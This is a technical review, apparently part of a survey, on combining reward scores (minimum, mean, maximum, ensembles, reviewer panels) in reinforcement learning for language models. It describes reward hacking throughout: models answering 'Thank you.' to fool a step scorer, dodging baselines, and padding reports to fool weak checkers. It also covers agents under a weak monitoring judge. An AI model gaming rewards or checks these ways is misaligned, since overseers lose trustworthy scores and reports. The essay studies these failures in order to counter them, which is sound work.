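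The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the model scored 82.5% when trained with the combined reward and 60.0% when trained with checked answers alone. Without that test, the combined reward's lead for this model shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly across the tests. All the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat high.

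It is also unclear how much of the stability comes from focusing on the worst step. Summing produces much larger credits than taking the minimum, and larger credits mean larger updates. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the stability to the minimum's narrower range. They didn't test the mean of the step scores, which has the same narrow range.

A comparison of temperatures comes closest to such a test. At T = 1, the worst step in the four-step example has only about half the total weight, so the rule is much closer to a mean than at low temperatures. Qwen2.5-7B still improved to 42.8% over 230 updates at this setting with 10% checked answers. T = 0.01 also gave 42.8%, and T = 0.1 gave 45.6%. However, the T = 0.1 scores are identical on every test to those of the run with no checked answers, so one set may be a mistake. A bounded reward may be enough to prevent the early collapse, and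 emphasizing the worst step may add less.

Summing doesn't always ruin training either. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues also trained models with a reward after each step. They describe the minimum only as a way to rank solutions, so they presumably summed the rewards as usual. One model's score on a mathematics test rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% after training with an outcome reward model. They penalized drift from the original model with a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.001 in the runs by Cheng and colleagues. The larger coefficient may have left less room for gaming the reward.

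### Gaming that survives the minimum

Scoring a chain by its worst step delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. In the run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, the scorer's reward rose sharply around update 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw gaming in every run that relied on step scores alone.

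They attribute the problem to the scorer judging each step from only the question and the steps so far, so it can't detect that a polite remark is the entire answer. Taking the minimum arguably makes this worse. Suppose the scorer gives "Thank you." a score of 0.9 and gives the steps of a correct ten-step solution scores from 0.7 to 0.9. The polite remark ranks higher by the minimum, 0.9 to 0.7, whereas the solution would rank higher by the sum, at least 7 to 0.9.

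The baseline created another way to game the reward. One version of training subtracted the group's average reward per step at every step, and a step's total included the subtractions from all later steps. If the average is 0.1, the first step of a ten-step solution loses 1.0, while the only step of a one-step solution loses 0.1. The scorer treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the model learned to reduce the loss by writing whole solutions without blank lines. Computing the baseline over tokens removed this incentive.

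Checked answers didn't always help. In a run that combined them with double weight on the step scores, some long, highly repetitive responses reached the right answer at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. The scorer's training data contained no such repetition, and the scorer did not penalize it. Withholding the correct-answer reward from these responses didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

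A worst-step rule can't catch an error that the scorer misses, because it only compares the scores it receives. If the scorer gives the wrong calculation in the four-step example 0.7 instead of −0.6, the minimum rises to 0.3, the score of the conclusion. Training then makes that kind of mistake more likely. When Lightman and colleagues collected labels, they chose highly rated solutions with wrong answers, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each.

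Such misses are common. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a flawed solution and recognise a correct solution, and combines the two accuracies into an F1 score. Cheng and colleagues' scorer achieved 57.5 out of 100, slightly above the previous best.

False alarms matter too, especially in long solutions. If a scorer wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct 20-step solution has a 33% chance of containing at least one such score. Under the minimum rule, a single false alarm determines the reward for the whole solution, while a mean would change only slightly.

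Another option is to count step scores only if the result passes a separate check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists PURE alongside Posterior-GRPO, which runs the code that the model writes and rewards the reasoning only if the code passes. This would stop a model from earning a reward with "Thank you.", but it requires a reliable check for every problem, and Cheng and colleagues checked only a tenth of theirs.

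### Later tests and successors

A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), credits PURE with suppressing gaming. This overstates even the original results, and an independent study found that the delay in gaming depends heavily on the scorer.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used PURE's code and training settings with two new scorers. They trained one on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, and the other on the same solutions without the labels. The second scorer learned to place the first error in each solution so that an ordinary language model gave a high probability to the resulting marks of "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps.

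With the scorer trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, compared with 270 for the same model in the original study. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred updates. With the unsupervised scorer, both models finished training on step scores alone with no sign of gaming. The 1.5B model averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% after training on checked answers.

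The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to game both scorers before training ended. Adding 10% checked answers didn't reliably prevent this, which weakens the original study's most practical recommendation.

The unsupervised scorer was harder to game than Cheng and colleagues' scorer, even though it averaged only about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for theirs. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary solutions is evidently a poor predictor of how well it resists gaming in training, and Gadetsky and colleagues say they can't fully explain the difference. They used the minimum in all their runs with step scores, so the evidence directly comparing the sum with the minimum still comes mostly from the original study.

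*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-step idea to training the scorer. The scorer learns only from whether final answers are right, on the assumption that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. After each step, it estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training compares the highest of these probabilities with whether the final answer was wrong.

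This strict version failed because the last estimate, which covers the whole solution, can match the verdict by itself, so the scorer stopped giving useful estimates for earlier steps. Jia and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the estimates, using the same kind of weights as PURE. The new scorer averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best of five other methods that need no human step labels. With a smaller model, the figures were 37.6 and 30.9.

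Jia and colleagues set the temperature to 1 in these experiments. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so at this temperature the worst step can have at most 2.7 times the weight of the best one, and the rule is closer to a mean than to a strict worst-step rule. In a separate comparison with a different model and data, a temperature of 0.2 worked best. The researchers did not use their scorer for reinforcement learning, where they describe gaming as an open problem.

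## Several reviewers scoring one output

When several reviewers score the same output, their scores all estimate its true quality. The lowest score may only come from the harshest reviewer or one that made a mistake, whereas in a team or a chain of reasoning it points to the weakest part of the work.

Suppose each reviewer either approves or rejects an output. Under the minimum rule, an output passes only if every reviewer approves it, and under the maximum rule it passes if at least one does. If three reviewers each approve 10% of bad outputs, and their mistakes are independent, the minimum rule passes 0.1% of bad outputs (0.1³) and the maximum rule passes 27.1% (1 − 0.9³). If each reviewer also rejects 10% of good outputs, the minimum rule rejects 27.1% of good outputs and the maximum rule rejects 0.1%. A majority vote passes 2.8% of bad outputs and rejects 2.8% of good ones.

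### Mistakes that reviewers share

The 0.1% figure assumes that the reviewers err independently. If instead 5% of bad outputs contain a flaw that fools all three reviewers, and each reviewer's total error rate stays at 10%, then each reviewer errs independently on about 5.3% of the remaining bad outputs.

| | Minimum (all approve) | Majority | Maximum (one approves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs passed, independent mistakes | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
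| Bad outputs passed, one shared flaw | 5.0% | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| Good outputs rejected, independent mistakes | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The shared flaw makes the minimum rule's error 50 times as large and leaves the rule hardly better than a majority vote. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because ten of them would still pass 5% of bad outputs under the minimum rule. They would also reject 65% of good outputs if their wrongful rejections stayed independent.

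Panels of language models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models classify about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their mistakes were independent. On about half of those 51 items, the models wrongly answered "contradiction". If such mistakes were approvals of bad work, a panel that required all nine approvals would still let about 5% of it through.

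The title refers to a standard formula for the number of independent reviewers whose average would be as reliable as the panel's:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18. For the three reviewers with the shared flaw, it is about 1.5.

This number describes the panel's average and can mislead a designer who uses the minimum. Suppose that in one panel of three reviewers, 5% of bad outputs fool everyone and, for each reviewer, a further 5% fool only that reviewer. In a second panel, no bad output fools everyone, but each pair of reviewers is fooled together by a different 5%. In both panels, each reviewer is fooled by 10% of bad outputs and each pair is fooled together by 5%, so the correlations and effective numbers are identical. But the minimum rule passes 5% of bad outputs in the first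 panel and none in the second. A designer who plans to use the minimum should therefore measure how often bad outputs fool the whole panel.

### The bias of the highest and lowest score

With graded scores, the minimum and maximum are biased even when no reviewer is. If three reviewers' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest error averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero and the lowest averages 0.85 below. With ten reviewers, both figures rise to 1.54.

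A bias that is the same for every output does no harm when training compares outputs, but reviewers are usually less reliable on unusual outputs. Suppose two outputs are equally good, and the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the familiar one and 0.2 on the unusual one. The maximum of three scores overstates the familiar output by 0.04 on average and the unusual one by 0.17, so it favours the unusual one. The minimum understates them by the same amounts, so it favours the familiar one. Training on the maximum therefore pushes the system towards outputs that the reviewers judge unreliably, while training on the minimum pushes it away from them. This is probably the best general argument for taking the minimum over a panel.

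However, if the reviewers are equally reliable on all outputs, the argument for the minimum no longer holds, and the mean is more accurate. With five reviewers, the mean has 0.45 times the random error of a single reviewer's score, and the minimum has 0.67 times.

Best-of-N selection adds a second bias, because it picks the output with the highest combined score. With 100 equally good outputs, a single reviewer's score overstates the winner's quality by about 2.5 standard deviations. The maximum of three reviewers' scores overstates it by about 2.9, the mean by 1.4, and the minimum by 0.9, even though the minimum understates the quality of a typical output.

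### Groups of reward models

Much of the experimental work on panels uses ensembles, or groups, of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum (which they call worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

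Suppose the five models score one response 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, perhaps because the first model is wrong, and all score another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean lowers the first response's score to 0.52 and leaves the second's at 1.5, so the second also ranks higher under that rule.

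To measure true quality, Coste and colleagues used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. This model labelled the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained the five smaller reward models on those labels, varying only the random seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

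They first used best-of-N selection, with up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. All three rules beat single reward models on the gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually led to worse choices as the number of responses grew, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced gaming, but they prevented it only when training also included a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. With flipped labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean, but only by about 20% when training penalised variance. The mean apparently did worse because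 it led the model towards responses that some of the five reward models overrated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models for each task. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best response from a set of 16 more than half the time.

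Ensembles helped more when their reward models were pretrained separately. In best-of-N selection of summaries with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. The judge for these comparisons was a still larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' mistakes. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more gaming of the reward in reinforcement learning.

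They then identified five habits that even the ensembles with separate pretraining rewarded:

- Assistants put their answers in list form about half the time, compared with 8% in the human data.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the posts.
- When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became very short.
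- They also left out numbers, which a summary can get wrong.

The researchers used the mean for this demonstration, but the minimum can't remove an error that every reviewer makes either, just as it can't catch a faulty reasoning step that the scorer misses. The minimum might have done a little better on lists. Only three of the five reward models led to lists half the time when used alone, so the other two may have rewarded lists less.

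The two studies reach different conclusions about the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues call it inferior overall, although the differences between rules were small and the minimum slightly beat the mean with smaller reward models on one task. Differences in the studies' settings probably explain most of the conflict. Coste and colleagues flipped labels, which made their reward models disagree much more from the start, and a minimum is good at removing errors that differ between reviewers. But human preferences contain regularities, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model can learn and training can then exaggerate. A single faulty reward model also had far more chances to do damage in the study by Coste and colleagues, who selected from up to 12,500 responses, compared with at most 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues.

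Taking the minimum requires comparable scores, but these aren't guaranteed here, because adding 5 to all of one reward model's scores for a prompt leaves its preferences between responses unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a training term that keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

### What a panel's scores can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of shared errors. In the simplest version, each reviewer's score is the true quality plus an error that all reviewers share plus an error of its own. Averaging J reviewers then leaves this much error:

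variance of the mean's error = variance of the shared error + (variance of own errors) / J

Averaging more reviewers' scores reduces only the reviewers' individual errors, not the error they share. Disagreement among reviewers, which Coste and colleagues used as a warning sign, also depends only on individual errors, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Switching to the minimum or maximum doesn't remove the shared error, because an error that adds 0.4 to every score also adds 0.4 to the lowest and the highest.

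Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the panel's scores can detect an error that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer gives an output 0.9, it may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.5 and contain something that raises every score by 0.4. Only outside evidence, such as a test that runs the code, can distinguish the two cases. A single stronger judge isn't quite enough, because its random mistakes can't be distinguished from the panel's shared error. Two outside checks make it possible to estimate the shared error correctly if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's.

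They also derive a limit on how much the reviewers' mean score can overstate the winner in best-of-K selection. The limit grows with the square root of log K. For 32 outputs, in units of one reviewer's error, it is 2.63 for a single reviewer and 1.32 for four independent ones. If the four reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.08, and adding more such reviewers cannot lower it below 1.86.

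*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the mean of n reward models approaches the result of training on a perfect one as n grows. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so four reward models halve it and 100 reduce it to a tenth. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent and that each is right on average about every output, so the shared error is zero. This result seems more favorable to averaging than the formula from Afrin and Shihab, but the two don't conflict, because under the same assumptions the formula also gives an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Five reward models that all overrate long summaries violate these assumptions, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such biases to future work.

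Their theorem doesn't cover the minimum. Even under ideal conditions, adding reviewers moves the minimum further from the true quality, while the mean approaches it. The lowest of five unbiased scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 too low.

The same paper also helps explain why Coste and colleagues needed a penalty for drift. In theory, the best possible training multiplies each output's weight by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If a reward model overrates an output by 1, the mistake multiplies that output's weight by a further 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

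Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly in a small experiment. Five judges scored 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each rule picked one attempt per problem. The minimum picked a correct attempt for 10.8% of the problems and the mean for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The best single judge picked a correct attempt for 7.5%, and a perfect judge would have done so for about 37%. In this experiment, choosing the minimum over the mean hardly affected the quality of the selected answer. After adjusting for each rule's typical score, the minimum inflated the winner's score more than the mean did, as expected from its larger random error. The experiment used only one task, and only 3% of the attempts were correct, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

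### Worst cases outside the panel

A minimum over a panel protects against a mistake only if at least one reviewer avoids it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a much larger set of possible rewards. They start from one imperfect reward function and a reference model whose behaviour is known. They then consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the imperfect one on that behaviour, and train the model to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true reward is somewhere in this set, the improvement over the reference model is at least

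r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the gain on the imperfect reward, in standard deviations, and D measures how far the new behaviour is from the reference. If P is 1 and D is 2, the guaranteed improvement at r = 0.9 is 0.46, so the change is worthwhile. At r = 0.4 the formula gives −0.52, and a cautious designer would keep the reference model.

This method can guard against a mistake that a whole panel shares, because it discounts any high score that requires very different behaviour. For the same reason, it can block real improvements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too cautious and offer a version that limits the set to rewards built from known features.

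In their language-model experiment, they report that an ensemble gave only a limited improvement in true reward and a lower worst-case reward than their method. They conclude that ensembles alone are insufficient. This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, who write that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate the problem in best-of-N selection. But the new method maximises worst-case reward, and the researchers also used that measure to choose r. On true reward, they claim only that their method is competitive with the alternatives. Coste and colleagues measured the gold score, and they too found that an ensemble needed an additional penalty in reinforcement learning.

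Caution earlier in training can have a different result. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. A higher value of one setting, β, kept the model closer to its starting point. They then continued training on the mean of three reward models while measuring accuracy on school mathematics. Their measure of damage, which adds up how far the reward ran ahead of accuracy, was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. More caution in the first stage therefore went with more gaming in the second.

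Even if this finding is right, it isn't evidence against the minimum rule, because Sahoo and colleagues never took a minimum over reward models. They used β to restrict the model before optimisation against the reward models began, whereas Coste and colleagues made the scores more conservative during optimisation.

The finding is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three values of β, and their second stage tied the high-β models more tightly to their new starting points, so the runs differed in two ways. Accuracy was ahead of the reward on their scale for most of the training, and in one run the gap reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value close to zero. They attribute the finding to a high β narrowing the range of responses, but their proof implies the opposite, and the measured range was almost the same in all three models.

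### When reviewers vote strategically

Reviewers may also adapt their votes to the rule for combining them. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make each juror's vote less informative. Their argument applies equally to a panel that must approve an output unanimously.

Suppose half of all outputs are good, and each of three reviewers independently forms a private impression that is right 90% of the time. They all want the panel to decide correctly and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. If approval must be unanimous, a reviewer's vote changes the result only when the other two approve. When a reviewer has a bad impression but the other two honestly approve, the two good impressions and one bad one make the output 90% likely to be good. The reviewer therefore does better to approve.

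If every reviewer always approved, the votes would contain no information, so that isn't an equilibrium either. In the equilibrium where all reviewers behave alike, each approves every output it considers good and about 23% of those it considers bad:

| Panel of three | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 2.9% | 21.3% |
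| Majority, honest votes | 2.8% | 2.8% |

When reviewers vote strategically, requiring unanimity is slightly worse than a majority vote at stopping bad outputs, even though stopping them is the main reason to require it. In this example, reviewers have no reason to vote dishonestly under the majority rule, because a reviewer's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and their impressions then cancel out.

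Adding reviewers makes the problem worse. When all ten reviewers on a panel must approve an output for it to pass, each approves about 74% of the outputs it considers bad, and the panel passes 6.7% of bad outputs. As the panel grows, this figure approaches 8.4%, whereas it would approach zero if reviewers voted honestly and made independent mistakes.

The result assumes that the reviewers care about the panel's decision rather than the accuracy of their own votes, and that they vote without first sharing their impressions. If they could talk and trusted one another, they could pool their impressions and then all vote the same way. The result also assumes that their mistakes are independent. When one flaw can mislead every reviewer, approval by the others is weaker evidence that an output is good, so a reviewer has less reason to ignore its own impression.

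Trained reviewers can learn to vote strategically without reasoning about strategy. If approval must be unanimous and the reviewers share a reward for the panel's decision, a reviewer's vote affects that reward only when all the others approve. Most outputs that the others all approve are good, even when this reviewer's impression is bad, so training initially makes rejection less likely. The same pressure applies to graded scores under the minimum rule, because a reviewer's score counts only when it is the lowest. Rewarding each reviewer for its own accuracy, for example on planted outputs of known quality, removes this pressure because the reward no longer depends on how the others vote.

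## Gaming when one component is weakly checked

In most teams, each component gets one score from one checker. If that checker is fooled, there is no second score for the same output to reveal the mistake, as there might be with a panel of reviewers. In the website team, the security reviewer can pad its report to raise its score to 0.9 while its true quality stays at 0.4. The programmer's 0.8 and the test writer's 0.7 are accurate.

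### What padding earns

| Rule | Reward with an honest report | Reward with a padded report | Gain | Binding component after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Test writer |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Security reviewer |

Padding the report raises the security reviewer's score above the test writer's, so under the minimum rule the reward now depends on the test writer's score. Improving the review from 0.4 to 0.5 would have raised the reward by 0.1 if the report were honest, but it doesn't change the reward when the report is padded. Training therefore puts pressure on the test writer, whose work was already better, and none on the security reviewer.

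Under the maximum rule, the false 0.9 becomes the reward that all the components share. If the programmer improves from 0.8 to 0.85, the reward stays the same, but if the reviewer, whose score is the least reliable, reaches 0.95 by padding, the reward rises.

The minimum rule offers the larger gain in this example, but padding the reviewer's score beyond 0.7 earns nothing more, because the test writer's honest score is then the lowest. Under the maximum rule, padding has no effect unless it lifts the reviewer's score above the programmer's 0.8, so a reviewer that could add only 0.3 would gain nothing. Any padding above 0.8 raises the reward. The minimum rule is therefore more exposed to small exaggerations by weak components, and the maximum rule to large ones by any component.

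It also matters which component has the poor checker. If the programmer could inflate its score from 0.8 to 1.0 and the other scores were accurate, the reward would stay the same under the minimum rule and rise by 0.2 under the maximum rule. A designer who uses the minimum rule should therefore put the most effort into checking the components that are likely to score lowest. If several components are weakly checked, each can inflate its score until it is no longer the lowest, and the minimum then reflects only the components with good checkers.

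### Discounting a doubtful score

A cautious designer can replace a doubtful score with the lowest true quality it could represent. If padding can raise a score by as much as 0.5, the reviewer's 0.9 counts as 0.4. The reviewer then sets the minimum again, at 0.4, and the maximum returns to the programmer's 0.8. Liu and colleagues use similar reasoning when they train against the worst reward function consistent with what they know.

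The discount lowers the scores of honest reports by the same amount. A reviewer whose report deserves 0.9 also counts as 0.4, so the team's reward is 0.4 even though every component has scored at least 0.7. A reviewer that honestly scores 0.4 counts as −0.1, and it can get back to 0.4 by padding its report. Padding therefore raises the team's reward by 0.5, compared with 0.3 without the discount. Training with the discount will probably produce the padding it was meant to correct for.

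If the checker has no top score, a reviewer that already pads as much as it can has to do better work to raise its score, so the discount restores some pressure to improve. But most checkers have a top score. If that score is 1, a reviewer with a true quality of 0.5 reaches it by padding and counts as 0.5 after the discount. Better reviews then can't raise its score, and because that score is still the lowest in the team, better work by the other components can't raise the reward either.

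A smaller discount does less damage. Any discount above 0.2 puts the padded report below the test writer's 0.7. With a discount of 0.25, the padded report counts as 0.65, and so does an honest report worth 0.9. The team's reward is then 0.65 for a website whose security review is worth 0.4, which is too high even though the right component determines the reward. In practice, the designer also has to find out how much padding can add, which requires checking some reports properly.

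### Random re-checks

Suppose the designer does check some reports properly. With probability p, an expert tests the security review against holes planted in the code, and if the report turns out to be padded, the reviewer's score becomes zero. We assume for now that the expert is always right and that the reviewer is trained on the system's reward.

Under the minimum rule, an honest report earns 0.4. A padded report earns 0.7 if nobody re-checks it and 0 if somebody does, so it earns 0.7 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of a re-check. Padding therefore earns less on average than honest reporting when p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

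Under the maximum rule, no re-check rate deters padding. An honest report earns the team 0.8, thanks to the programmer. A padded report earns 0.9 if it gets through, and if it doesn't, the reviewer's score falls to zero but the programmer's 0.8 still stands. The reviewer has nothing to lose. The table adds the mean and the product for comparison:

| Rule | Honest | Padded, not re-checked | Padded, re-checked | Re-check rate that deters padding |
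|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | Above 43% |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | None |
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Above 56% |
| Product | 0.224 | 0.504 | 0 | Above 56% |

The minimum needs the fewest re-checks because it limits how much padding can raise the reward but passes on the whole penalty. A re-check rate of 43% still takes a lot of expert time. A harsher penalty lowers the rate needed. If a padded report scores −2.3 instead of 0 when caught, re-checking 10% of reports is enough. A milder penalty may not deter padding at all. If the expert only corrects the score to 0.4, a reviewer caught padding does no worse than an honest one, so padding raises its expected reward at any re-check rate below 100%.

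The required re-check rate also depends on how far the reviewer lags behind the other components. With a penalty of zero, the rate under the minimum rule is one minus the ratio of the reviewer's true quality to the lowest score among the others. The rate is 86% of reports at a true quality of 0.1 and 14% at 0.6. Designers therefore need the most re-checks early in training, when the reviewer is at its worst.

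Harsher penalties on the score don't help under the maximum rule, because a low score doesn't change the system's reward, however low it is. The penalty has to reach the reviewer another way. One option is to set the reviewer's own training reward to zero whenever a re-check exposes padding, while its teammates keep theirs. At a re-check rate of p, padding then earns 0.9 × (1 − p) on average, against 0.8 for honesty, so a rate above 11% deters it. Training the reviewer only on its own score would also work, at a rate above 56%. Both solutions give up the assumption that every component is trained on the system's reward, and re-checks fail under the maximum rule only because of that assumption.

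Experts make mistakes when they re-check reports. If the expert catches 80% of padded reports and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, the required re-check rate under the minimum rule rises from 43% to 58%. An expert who catches less than 43% of padded reports can't deter padding with a zero score, even by checking every report.

Re-checks should also begin before padding becomes a habit, because a component in training has no access to the re-check rate and learns only from how its attempts turn out. If every attempt in a group contains a padded report, some earn 0 and others 0.7, but only because of which reports happened to be re-checked, so the updates have no consistent direction. Training can favour honesty only if some reports are more honest than others.

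### Pay for work that is hard to measure

Employers who pay for measured results face a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. One South Carolina teacher went further in 1989 and gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. This is gaming in the same sense as the padded report.

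In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each. Effort on one task makes it harder to put effort into the others, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. They conclude that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it for effort. A fixed wage is sometimes best, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

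A fixed reward gives an AI component the same reward for every attempt, so group-relative training would leave its behaviour unchanged. That may be the right choice for the security reviewer if the untrained model already writes honest reports, since training on the judge's scores could mostly teach it to pad them. When the reviewer has the lowest score, the minimum rule does nearly the opposite. The gradient of the combined reward with respect to the reviewer's score is 1, compared with 0.33 under the mean, so the component with the least reliable score gets the strongest incentive.

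Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and poorly measured tasks to another, with weaker rewards. The website team already separates the two kinds of task, because the programmer and the security reviewer are different agents. But a shared reward undoes much of the benefit, because it makes the programmer's training depend on the reviewer's unreliable score.

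The economic case for rewarding joint success is better when the parts of a job are worth much more together than separately. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study a worker who would rather concentrate on one activity and an employer who needs several. In their model, the best scheme pays large rewards only for success on more than one dimension. It is typically "nonmonotone", meaning that one more success doesn't always bring higher pay. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, note that outcomes in that model are binary. With pass-or-fail scores, the minimum and the product are both 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise, so the result supports either rule over the mean. It gives less guidance on graded scores.

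Ederer and colleagues work with graded results. A worker does two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The cost of effort is

cost = ½ × (effort on the easier task + λ × effort on the harder task)²

where λ is at least 1. If both tasks pay the same, the worker does only the easier one, even if λ is 1.01. The employer could pay more for the harder task, but a worker with the opposite preference would then choose that contract and do only the better-paid task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed, linear pay schemes gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks. A weighted sum of scores has the same weakness when the designer doesn't know which part of a job a component finds easier.

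Their solution is to hide the weights. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. In the main version, the employer decides at random which task will count for more. A worker who dislikes risk then balances effort between the two tasks as insurance.

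This version probably wouldn't work for AI components, because reinforcement learning roughly maximises the average reward, so it doesn't train components to avoid risk. If the website team's reward were the score of one component chosen at random, the average reward would be the mean score, 0.633. A designer could imitate risk aversion by rewarding the logarithm of the chosen score. The average reward would then be the logarithm of the geometric mean, which favours balanced scores.

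In an earlier draft, *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2014) analyse a second version that comes closer to the minimum rule. The employer sees both results before choosing the weights, and chooses the ones that give the lower wage. If each of the two possible wages depends on one task alone, the worker is paid for the worse result.

This works even without risk aversion. With risk aversion set to zero in the draft's formula, if the harder task takes twice as much effort, the worker favours the easier one until the harder one scores lower two-thirds of the time. When each measure has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, that happens at an effort gap of only 0.06. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap grows to 0.18, because luck more often decides which result is worse. Under equal fixed pay, the worker would ignore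 the harder task completely.

The draft also identifies cases where a plain sum with fixed weights is better. If the worker finds both tasks equally easy, the sum gets the same effort with less risk, because random errors partly cancel. The sum is also better if the employer would rather have the worker specialise, or if the worker's preference is so strong that even the hidden weights can't get them to put any effort into the harder task. Rewarding by the worst measure is better when balance matters, the worker's preference is hidden but weak, and the errors are small or similar across tasks.

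These conditions don't cover a padded report. Ederer and colleagues define gaming broadly enough to include improving "apparent, though not actual, performance", but in their model the worker games the measures only by neglecting one task for another. The errors in the measures are random and average zero, so the worker can't raise a measure without working. If the worker could easily fake a good result on the harder task, the minimum rule would pay for the fake result together with real work on the easier task. The economic argument for rewarding the worst measure is therefore that it discourages neglect, and it holds only to the extent that the measures can't be faked.

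### Three agents and a weak judge

There is little experimental evidence on how reward rules affect gaming in teams of language models. The most relevant study is a 2026 student project for a Stanford course, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, in which Park trained teams of three agents to solve programming problems. Each agent was a language model with 8 billion parameters and its own adapter. The agents took turns in a group chat, for up to eight turns. Park told them the chat was private, but a smaller model with 3 billion parameters read the whole conversation and the final code and gave a score between 0 and 1. This judge never saw the tests for the code, which Park ran separately without using the results in training.

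Park compared three ways of rewarding the agents from the judge's scores. With a shared reward, every agent got the judge's score for the team. With individual grades, the judge also scored each agent's contribution, and each agent got its own score. With counterfactual credit, an agent got the difference between the team's score and the score after Park's system replaced that agent's contribution with a newly generated one.

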